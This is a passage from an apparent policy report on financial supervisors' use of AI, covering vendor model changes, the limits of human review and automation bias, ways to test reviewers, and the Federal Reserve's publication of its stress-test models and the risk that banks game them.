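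A record of the model's output is more useful than the ability to rerun the model, because a new run may produce different text even with the same settings. But the authority also needs the model itself to test how removing the cited passage or changing the bank's name would have affected the output.

### When the model belongs to a vendor

An authority that uses a vendor's model over the internet may be unable to rerun the version behind an earlier decision. The vendor can change the model without changing its name, or withdraw an old version while a court case is pending. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. If a model changed similarly in the middle of a review cycle, the supervisor might start treating banks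 differently without noticing.

Vendors also withhold information. Some show only a summary of the model's written reasoning, and few disclose the training data in enough detail for a supervisor to tell whether it included a settled case. The authority must still give reasons for its decisions, and it can't excuse a gap in its explanation by saying that the vendor considers the method a trade secret.

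FINMA runs its desk-review prototype on its own infrastructure. An authority that holds its own copy of a model can keep old versions as long as it needs them, repeat past analyses and avoid sending confidential files to an outside company. It can also adapt the model. The BIS describes a project that retrained openly available models on thousands of central-bank speeches and papers, which raised their accuracy in interpreting monetary terms from 50–60% to about 90%. But the authority has to pay for computers and specialists, and it may have to accept a less capable model. It may still know little about how the developer trained the model.

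If an authority relies on a vendor, it can require advance notice of changes and access to a fixed version of the model throughout the review cycle and until the time for appeals has passed. A vendor may refuse, particularly if the authority is a small customer. The authority could still use the model to locate passages, as long as inspectors read the documents and base the letter on what they establish. Using the model to rank banks or judge their governance would be much harder to defend, because the authority could not explain from the documents alone why one bank came out worse than another.

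## What human reviewers add and when they fail

When supervisors describe their use of AI, they often promise a human in the loop, such as an inspector who reads the documents before signing a letter. How well this protects a bank depends on what the inspector can see, how many cases are waiting and what happens to an official who rejects the model's output.

### Four tasks for one person

The Cambridge SupTech Lab expects the people who oversee a supervisor's AI to monitor it, add context, raise unclear cases for discussion and take responsibility for acting on its output. Some countries' laws, including Germany's, also reserve discretion for officials.

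Suppose a model proposes a capital add-on of 1.5% for Aldermere. The official who reviews it can catch an error, such as the model counting a portfolio of property loans that the bank sold in March. She can add context if she knows that a new chief risk officer has begun to repair the bank's controls. She can use discretion to decide whether ordering the bank to finish those repairs would do more good than requiring extra capital. She takes responsibility for the result by signing the letter.

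A human reviewer needs the bank's data to catch an error, knowledge of the bank to add context, and legal authority to choose another measure. She can take responsibility simply by signing, though the lab argues that people can answer for a complex model only if they have tools that explain it.

Approving individual cases and overseeing the whole system require different information. Suppose a new reporting form leaves one liquidity field blank and the model treats the blank as zero. The official reviewing a single bank, Aldermere, sees surprisingly poor liquidity and may believe it. A colleague who monitors the output for all banks sees that liquidity alerts have tripled since Monday, but would not know that Aldermere sold its property loans.

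### Reviewing 288 flagged firms

Most reviewers work through a list of firms that a model has flagged. Suppose a supervisor oversees 5,000 firms, of which 1% have a serious problem. Its model flags 80% of these firms and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 248 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 4,702 | 4,712 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

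Only 40 of the 288 flags are right, or 14%, although the model classifies about 95% of all firms correctly. If reviewers recognise 90% of the real problems and 90% of the false alarms, they keep the flags on 36 firms with problems and about 25 without, which raises the share of flags that are right to 59%. Reviewing all 288 firms at two hours each takes one person about 15 weeks.

Reviewers may also be tempted to stop looking because so few flags are real problems. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 86% of the time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

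Reviewers who see only the flagged firms also cannot find the ten problem firms that the model missed. An official who opened unflagged files at random would have to read about 470, on average, to find one of them.

### Do reviewers follow the model too readily?

The experiment closest to financial work tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

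Training may not be enough to stop reviewers from relying on wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half the doctors received correct advice from a language model and scored 85% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73%.

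Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms. When the supposed AI suggested the right category, the least experienced readers were correct 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it suggested a wrong one, the figures fell to 20% and 46%.

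These studies show that bad advice does harm, but people might follow bad advice from a colleague just as often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. A supervisor should therefore worry about any confident recommendation attached to a file, including one from a senior colleague.

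Reviewers can also do their job well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a computed risk score, and a technical fault once made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a manager's approval to override it. The staff had other information about each family, as bank supervisors do about each bank.

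Some professionals trust a model too little. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford et al., 2022) found that auditors challenged a company's accounting estimates less strongly when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Supervisory staff who reacted the same way would underuse a good model, which would benefit banks with optimistic accounts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This supports human review of a bank's governance, which supervisors can assess better than models can. The case for having officials adjust a narrow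 forecast of loan losses is weaker.

None of these experiments tested bank supervisors, who usually have days instead of minutes to review a case, can telephone the bank, and can discuss hard cases in teams. These advantages should make them better reviewers than the participants, but supervisors also get less feedback. A radiologist may see a biopsy result within weeks, whereas an official who lowers an add-on may wait years to find out whether that was a mistake, and may never find out if the bank survives.

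A score can also change which aims an official considers. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public decide simulated cases, including applications for government loans. Showing them a risk score made them more cautious about lending, even apart from any effect on their estimates of the risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. An official who sees Aldermere's chance of distress in large type might give less thought to the local businesses that borrow from it.

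### Do explanations improve decisions?

In several experiments, explanations mainly made people more willing to accept advice instead of helping them tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations did no better with the AI's help than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

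Even an interpretable model can hinder human reviewers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a simple formula with two inputs and their weights, while others saw a longer formula or a black box. People with the simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

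Other experiments found a benefit when the explanation made checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation let them verify the suggested route quickly. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues gave factory inspectors and radiologists images with suspicious areas highlighted. Compared with colleagues who saw only the AI's score, the inspectors were about 8 percentage points more accurate and the radiologists about 5.

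An expert can look at a highlighted area and judge it. The equivalent for an inspector is a link to the minutes in which Aldermere's board waived its lending limit. A note that property lending contributed 0.6 points to a score is harder to check, because that contribution doesn't appear in the bank's files. The note may be useful to the designers, but a supervisor has little reason to expect that adding it to every case file will help reviewers catch more errors.

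Reviewers' opinions of explanations are not enough to judge whether the explanations help them catch wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for instance by making them decide before they could see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

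### The 2026 debate

FINMA wants a person involved in every significant intervention. The FCA has made a similar commitment. Its work programme for 2026/27 includes generative AI to review documents but keeps human decision-making central to regulatory action, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. The best argument for this position is that a bank can point out to an official something the system's designers never thought of, and the official can act on it before the decision takes effect.

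In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, had questioned how much such review achieves. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. This is hard to dispute for some tasks. The FCA handles a billion rows of market data a day, so nobody could approve each result, and a senior official who answers for the whole system has good reason to test it. But a system with an acceptable error rate can still be wrong about Aldermere. The bank could then hold that official responsible, but nobody would necessarily review its case.

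In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they generally assign people tasks that, according to the evidence, people cannot do well. He therefore objects to relying on human review, and argues that these policies make matters worse by giving governments a justification for using flawed tools. When a tool fails, the blame can fall on the front-line official who approved its output instead of the people who bought or built it.

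Green proposes that before using a model, an authority should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show by experiment that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. The public or its representatives would then have a say before the authority could proceed. This would be demanding for a small supervisor, and a poor experiment could make a flawed tool seem legitimate, just as a reviewer's signature can. Still, an authority that relies on reviewers to catch errors should be able to say how many they catch. An official is still needed where the law requires discretion, but Green's evidence shows that appointing one is not enough.

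### The FCA's plan for case reviews

The FCA may soon test these arguments. In June 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, to work alongside supervisors' judgement (Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). His statement is more tentative than Resch's article, which described such agents as already in use. An FCA review published in July recommended making AI-enabled supervision a priority, according to MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA now plans to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervision and intervening faster.

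Rathi gave more detail in a speech on 22 October. The draft the FCA posted says agents could review cases, combine firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details to staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system. The draft sets no timetable.

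Rathi's reason is speed. *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns* (Lyon, 2026) reports him saying that threats to market integrity were as serious as he had seen them and that legislation responds too slowly. The FCA may also have more firms to supervise. EconoTimes notes that a reform still awaiting legislation would put about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses under its anti-money-laundering supervision, in stages from late 2028. If the model in the earlier example screened all of them with the same error rates, it would flag 3,450 businesses, about 480 of them correctly. At two hours per flag, the FCA would need about four full-time reviewers.

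Under this plan, specialists would judge files that an agent had assembled, and the agent could leave out an important document, such as the appendix to Aldermere's credit policy. The FCA could measure this risk by having another official assemble some of the files by hand, without access to the agent's versions, and comparing the two sets.

### Testing the reviewers

A supervisor can ask officials to record their own rating before they see the model's, which shows how often they change their minds after seeing it. Suppose officials rate 100 banks, disagree with the model on 30 and switch to its rating on 24 of those. A log that compares only final ratings with the model's would show just six overrides. If later inspections show that the model was right on 14 of the 24 banks and the officials were right on the other 10, deferring to the model corrected 14 ratings and made 10 wrong.

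Deciding first may also preserve reviewers' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they started using AI, although other changes over the period could explain part of the drop. But people who decide first may cling to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Busy officials might also enter a careless first rating because they know the model's is coming.

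**Planted errors** test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A supervisor could add 20 altered files to a year's work, some with a false alarm and some with a real problem that the model appears to have cleared. If reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is 70%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. The result will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's real ones, or if reviewers read more carefully because they expect a test. Someone must remove every altered file before it can affect a real firm.

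Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, reported that job-centre clerks changed the category an algorithm gave to unemployed people in only 0.58% of cases. A rate that low may mean that the review is a formality, but it would also be reasonable if the algorithm were almost always right. For the 288 flagged firms, reviewers should reject about 86% of the flags, so even a 50% override rate would be far too low. A high rate isn't proof of good judgement either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A supervisor therefore has to check how the overridden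 cases turned out. If it sets a target for overrides, officials will change correct scores to meet it.

**Time per case** can reveal that no review took place. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to consider a patient's circumstances. Longer times are harder to interpret because an official may leave a file open while doing something else. A quick decision may also be right when the error is obvious. Requiring a minimum time would mostly lead officials to keep files open longer. The supervisor can learn more from which documents officials opened and whether they spent longer on the cases where the model was wrong.

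None of this helps if officials lack the authority to refuse, and even a little extra work can discourage them from refusing. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, and those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions. Constrained judgement creates a similar incentive, because officials must justify changing a score in writing but may be able to leave it alone without giving a reason. A supervisor could ask for a short reason in both cases and let reviewers suspend a tool when they repeatedly find the same fault.

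To measure reviewers' authority to refuse a model's decision, the supervisor can record how many refusals there were, how often managers reversed them and how long each one delayed the case. A year without refusals could mean that the model is good or that staff have learned not to object. Planting errors in some files helps to distinguish the two. If reviewers point out the errors when asked in private but still approve the files, more training in how the model works will not fix the problem.

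## Publishing the model: the Federal Reserve's stress tests

In the Federal Reserve's stress tests, a formula turns the models' projections into part of each large bank's capital requirement, so Fed staff have little room to adjust the result, unlike the ECB's teams when they score a bank. A bank that thinks its requirement is wrong therefore has to dispute the model, and until 2025 banks could see only part of the model. The Fed has since published the equations, which lets banks check the results but may also help them get around the test.

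### From a recession to a capital requirement

The test covers banks with at least $100 billion of assets. For each test, the Fed designs a hypothetical recession. Unemployment usually rises to at least 10%, while interest rates and the prices of houses, commercial property and shares fall, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, describes twenty-one component models that project each bank's results over nine quarters. Some estimate losses on loans, others losses on securities and trading, and others income and expenses. The rest combine these results into a capital ratio. The models assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending in a recession.

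Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of core capital, a ratio of 12%. The models project $17 billion of losses on loans and trading, partly offset by $11 billion of income after expenses. Ignoring tax, the bank's capital falls by $6 billion to $18 billion, which lowers the ratio by 3.0 percentage points to 9%.

The formula in force in December 2026 converts this into the **stress capital buffer**:

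buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

If the bank plans to pay $0.8 billion in dividends, or 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.4%. This is added to a 4.5% minimum, and the most systemically important banks also face a surcharge. Without a surcharge, the bank needs capital of 7.9%, or $15.8 billion. If its capital falls below that, the rules restrict its dividends and bonuses.

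The Fed designed the models to treat banks alike, even if this means ignoring some of a bank's circumstances. It applies standard assumptions where data are missing. For example, if a bank's loan data are too poor to use, the Fed may assign a loss rate higher than about 90% of other banks have. But the models do allow for some differences that matter. They leave out mortgages insured by two federal agencies, because the government would bear the losses. Aldermere's supervisor overlooked this when it wrote a formula with no input for state guarantees. If a model is published, a bank can find such a gap before the model sets its requirement.

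### What averaging changes

Suppose the models project a fall of 4.6 points in the following year. With the same dividends, the bank's buffer rises to 5.0%, and it needs another $3.2 billion of capital. If the Fed averaged the two projected falls, the result would be 3.8 points, the buffer would be 4.2%, and the bank would need only $1.6 billion of additional capital.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the result changed. The table below compares a bank whose results fluctuate with one whose risk has permanently risen.

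| Projected fall in years 1 to 4 | Buffer in years 2 to 4, latest test only | Buffer in years 2 to 4, two-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 4.6, 3.0, 4.6 | 5.0%, 3.4%, 5.0% | 4.2%, 4.2%, 4.2% |
| 3.0, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 | 5.0%, 5.0%, 5.0% | 4.2%, 5.0%, 5.0% |

Averaging removes the fluctuations at the first bank but leaves the second bank's buffer $1.6 billion too low for a year. The two banks have identical results in year 2, so nobody can tell them apart at that point.

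The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half. Averaging two years' results would have that effect if each year's result were independent of the last, because the average changes by only half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago. If results rise steadily, however, averaging doesn't reduce the yearly change and makes the requirement lag behind the risk. This lag is the Levy Economics Institute's main objection.

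In 2026 the lag would have worked against most banks, because the average projected fall had shrunk from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that averaging would have increased the projected fall for 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026. The Levy note attributes the shrinking falls to high interest rates, which raise banks' projected income in the test and also reduce the value of their fixed-rate assets, but much of that loss is not counted in the capital ratio. If so, averaging temporarily offsets a flaw in the test, but once the Fed fixes the flaw, averaging will delay the effect of the fix.

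Averaging also makes the information older. Under the proposed calendar, the 2028 test would use balance sheets from September 2027 and set buffers for the whole of 2029. Half of that result would come from the previous test, whose balance sheets would be more than three years old by the end of 2029.

### The dispute over secret models

Banks complained that the buffer was unpredictable and impossible to check. Goldman Sachs's buffer fell from 6.2% after the 2024 test to 3.4% after the 2025 test. A bank deciding whether to make ten-year loans can't easily plan around a requirement that changes this much, even when the change is in the bank's favour.

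Under its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), the Federal Reserve had described the structure of its models, listed the main variables and given projected loss rates for groups of loans and for sample portfolios. A bank could use this to judge whether a result was plausible but not to reproduce it. Banks could also ask the Fed to reconsider their capital buffers. After such requests, the Fed cut Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in 2024 and Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3% in 2025. These corrections show that banks could contest a result with partial information, but they also suggest that other errors may have gone unnoticed.

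On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on its models and scenarios and make the results less volatile. It cited changes in administrative law. The Supreme Court had ruled that June that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. On 24 December the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that they argued the Fed should put the scenarios through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and responds to the public's views. They made the same argument about the models, but did not ask the court to end stress testing. Notice and comment would let banks challenge the method before the Fed used it, whereas a bank would use the duty to give a reasoned decision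 to challenge its own result.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with the banks. She was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

In April the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed averaging results over two years and moving the date on which new buffers take effect from 1 October to 1 January. It said it did not intend to change the overall amount of capital materially. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on the models, the framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. The Fed's governing Board approved this second proposal by six votes to one, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. At the same time, the Fed published the models' equations, variables, coefficients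 and limitations, and the alternatives it had considered.

In February the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, dissented, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that notice and comment would make the tests stagnate and that the freeze showed this was already happening. The Fed ran the 2026 test but confirmed in June that buffers would stay at their 2025 levels, with 2.5% for banks new to the test (Federal Reserve, 2026).

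The freeze made the requirements outdated, as Barr said, but not necessarily too low. Averaging can raise a bank's 2026 figure only if its 2025 figure was higher. For the 16 banks in Risk.net's analysis, the freeze therefore kept the result of the harsher 2025 test. The other six banks' buffers may have been too low for their current risks.

On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted both sets of changes. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was again six to one. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bao writes that the final rules largely follow the proposals. The Fed will seek comments every year on its scenarios and any material change to its models. Averaging starts in 2028, so that the calculation uses only models that have been open to comment. Barr dissented again, warning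 that the changes would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient.

As of December 2026, the models are public, but the buffers in force still come from the 2025 test, which the Fed ran before publishing the models.

### How banks could exploit a published model

Suppose the published model projects losses of 8% on office loans and 4% on warehouse loans, but both would lose 6% in a real recession. If the bank in the earlier example replaces $10 billion of office loans with warehouse loans, its projected losses fall by $400 million and its buffer by 0.2 percentage points, although the bank is no safer.

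If ten banks do the same, they move $100 billion into warehouse loans. Competition for borrowers may lead them to accept weaker ones, so the loans could lose far more than 6%. All ten banks would then lose money at once, in the market where the model shows the least risk. In its proposal, the Federal Reserve calls this danger "model monoculture". It adds that banks might invest less in their own risk models or make them resemble the Fed's, so that fewer people would look for what the Fed had missed.

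Banks can also use a published scenario to work out which assets to sell just before the Fed measures their balance sheets and buy back afterwards. There is some evidence of similar behaviour under the old rules. In *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter a test used as its starting point, then let them fall again.

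In response, the Fed proposed moving the measurement date from 31 December to 30 September and publishing the draft scenario by 15 October. Banks would then see the draft too late to change the balance sheet that the Fed will test. For trading losses, the Fed proposed choosing the measurement date from a whole year instead of five months. These changes make temporary window dressing harder, but they don't prevent a bank from making a lasting move into warehouse loans, because the same model may apply for years, while a scenario applies to only one test.

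Publication can also slow improvements to the model. Under the proposal, the Fed would have to seek comments before making a change that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points. During the pandemic, hotel vacancies reached levels the property model couldn't handle, and the Fed adjusted the model in the middle of a test to get sensible results. Under the proposal, it could no longer make such an adjustment immediately if the effect was that large.

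The thresholds also allow small changes to add up without advance comment. The Fed assesses each change separately, so it could make four changes that each lower one bank's ratio by 0.15 points. Together they would raise that bank's buffer by up to 0.6 points, although the bank could read about the changes before it received its result.

### The model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American stress test shows what can go wrong with a published model. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Congress told the office to set part of the companies' capital requirement with a stress test covering ten years. The law required the office to publish the model and to write the rules precisely enough that someone else could run the test and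 get the same result. The rules took almost a decade to complete and came into force in the early 2000s.

In early 2008 the test still showed that both companies had more capital than they needed. That September the government took control of them, and it eventually provided more than $187 billion in support.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes the failure to two main faults. The regulator never updated the model's specification or parameters while the rules were in force, even as the mortgage market changed, and the house-price scenario was too mild. Each fault led the model to underestimate mortgage losses, and therefore the capital the companies needed.

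Publication did not cause the second fault, the mild scenario. Congress had tied the scenario to the worst mortgage losses that any sizeable region had suffered, so a secret test would have been just as mild. It is less clear whether publication caused the first fault, the failure to update the parameters. They were part of a detailed public rule, so changing them required a new rulemaking, which may have discouraged the regulator. But the regulator could have started one, and agencies also neglect models that nobody outside can see.

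The companies may have exploited the model, since anyone could work out which mortgages needed little capital under the rules. But a secret model with the same outdated parameters and mild scenario would also have underestimated the losses. The case is therefore better evidence that legal procedures can leave a model out of date than that publishing a model leads to gaming. The Fed's proposal also cites it only as an example of an outdated model.

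The Fed's new rules guard against a simple repeat of past problems, because the Fed writes a new scenario every year and, under the proposal, can re-estimate a model's coefficients with new data without asking for comments. A new kind of risk would be harder to address. If lenders stopped checking borrowers' incomes, as many did before 2008, the Fed might need to add a variable to the model. If that change was material, the Fed would have to publish it and respond to comments before using it, while the lending continued.

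### The case for publication

Before 2025, banks could already learn a good deal about the models by comparing their results over many years and with other banks' results. Bräuning and Fillat found in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019) that tested banks' portfolios had become more alike, and that banks with poor results moved towards the portfolios of those that had done well. This convergence happened while the models were secret, and full publication could speed it up.

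Publication also helps outsiders find the errors that make gaming worthwhile. In the warehouse example, the bank gains only because the model underestimates losses on warehouse loans. If those loans were safer, moving into them would be the response the Fed wanted. A researcher with access to the equations could show that the 4% estimate is too low. But a bank that profits from the error has no reason to report it, and has good reason to say that the 8% estimate for office loans is too high. The Fed should therefore expect banks' comments to lower its loss estimates more often than they raise them, and it will need academics and its own staff to look for estimates that are too low.

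Another reply is that examiners can detect gaming. An official quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said supervisors would closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure the banks held enough capital. This could work for a sudden $10 billion move into warehouses, but less well for a gradual one. It also brings back some of the unpredictability that publication was supposed to remove, because a bank can calculate the model's result but can't predict the examiner's reaction.

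In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams show with a mathematical model that keeping the test secret deters gaming but can also deter useful lending, because a bank avoids a sound investment if it can't tell how the regulator will treat it. Secrecy can therefore be worse than disclosure, particularly when the regulator can tighten the standard for passing and is very uncertain about the banks' characteristics. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how much lending the Fed's secrecy prevented.

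In a September 2025 speech reported by GARP, Barr argued that the old system was less secret than its critics suggest, because the Fed already disclosed a substantial amount. He also credited the tests with helping to raise large banks' capital ratios from 5% to at least 12% since the financial crisis. That increase shows the value of stress testing, but it is weak evidence for keeping the models secret, because a demanding public test would also have required banks to raise capital.

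### Between secrecy and full publication

A supervisor can disclose a model in part, and the options differ in what they let a bank check and exploit.

| What the supervisor discloses | What a bank can check | What remains open to gaming or error |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and variables, without parameters | Whether the model considers the right factors | The bank can't recalculate its result, but learns which features of its loans matter |
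| Projected losses on sample portfolios | Whether its own loans get similar treatment | With enough samples, the bank can estimate the parameters |
| A detailed breakdown of the bank's own results | Which loans and income drive its buffer | The bank can't check how the model treats its competitors |
| The full model, to independent reviewers only | Nothing directly, but it gets an outside check | Reviewers may miss errors that only the bank would notice |
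| Equations and parameters, to everyone | The whole calculation for its own data | The bank can search for the cheapest way to lower its buffer |

Publishing sample portfolios instead of the equations can reveal almost as much about the model. Suppose the supervisor publishes a projected loss of 3% on loans worth 60% of the property's value and 5% on otherwise identical loans worth 80%. A bank can infer that each extra percentage point in the loan-to-value ratio adds about 0.1 percentage points to the projected loss. With a few hundred such samples, it could reconstruct much of the model. The supervisor can limit this by publishing fewer samples, but then fewer banks will find one that resembles their own loans.

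Independent review gives banks no help in gaming the model, and reviewers can compare the treatment of all banks, which no single bank can do. Since 2012 the Fed has had a council of outside academics to advise on checking its models, but it does not publish the results of its internal validation. In the 2025 proposal it asked whether it should. Publishing the results could show the public where the models perform badly, but it would show banks too. Review alone is hard to reconcile with a bank's right to contest its own requirement, because the bank would have to rely on experts it didn't choose.

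Publishing a black-box model would bring much less benefit than publishing a regression, and most of the danger of gaming would remain. Many of the Fed's models are regressions, which a bank can follow once it has the equations. A bank could not follow a published neural network, but it could still use it to search for the portfolio with the lowest buffer. The Fed's distinction between new data and a new model would also be harder to apply, because retraining a random forest can change which variables it uses and how it combines them.

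Some critics of the reform would avoid the dilemma by separating the test from capital requirements. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* describes Barr's alternative, in which the Fed would raise minimum capital requirements and make the stress test non-binding. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

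Under this approach, the binding requirement would come from simple public rules that banks could check, and the Fed could change its exploratory models as often as it liked. However, fixed minimums distinguish less between safe and risky banks. If the Fed demanded more capital from a bank because of an unpublished test, that test would again determine a legal requirement, and the bank would have the same reason to demand to see the model.

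## Weighing efficiency gains against the cost of explanation

Publishing models, keeping records and testing reviewers all take staff time, and saving staff time is one of the main reasons authorities adopt AI. Whether it is practical for a supervisor to explain its decisions therefore depends on how much staff time its tools save, and also on how much accuracy, if any, it loses by choosing a model it can explain.

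### What authorities have measured

Few authorities have published before-and-after figures. Hoppe credits Heimdall with helping to shorten the ECB's fit-and-proper assessments by 12 days in 2024. But the ECB has not published a comparison of similar cases with and without the tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days the tool saved. Days are also a poor measure of work, because a file may spend most of them waiting for someone to answer a question.

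The ECB also runs over a hundred software robots, which in the best case finish repetitive tasks 15 times faster than people. One helps to calculate the capital that the ECB recommends to each bank on top of its requirements. These robots follow fixed steps that staff can read, so the speed-up reduces explainability only slightly.

S&P Global reports that CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, used AI that interprets text to cut the time for analysing a green-bond disclosure from four hours to ten minutes. The tool, built with the University of Trento, looks for misleading sustainability claims. An unnamed central bank told S&P Global in an interview that an AI agent had shortened its risk reviews from a week to less than a day. The second figure is an anecdote, and S&P Global wrote the report with a company that works in suptech. The report gives no error rate for either tool, so the faster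 reviews may also be missing more problems.

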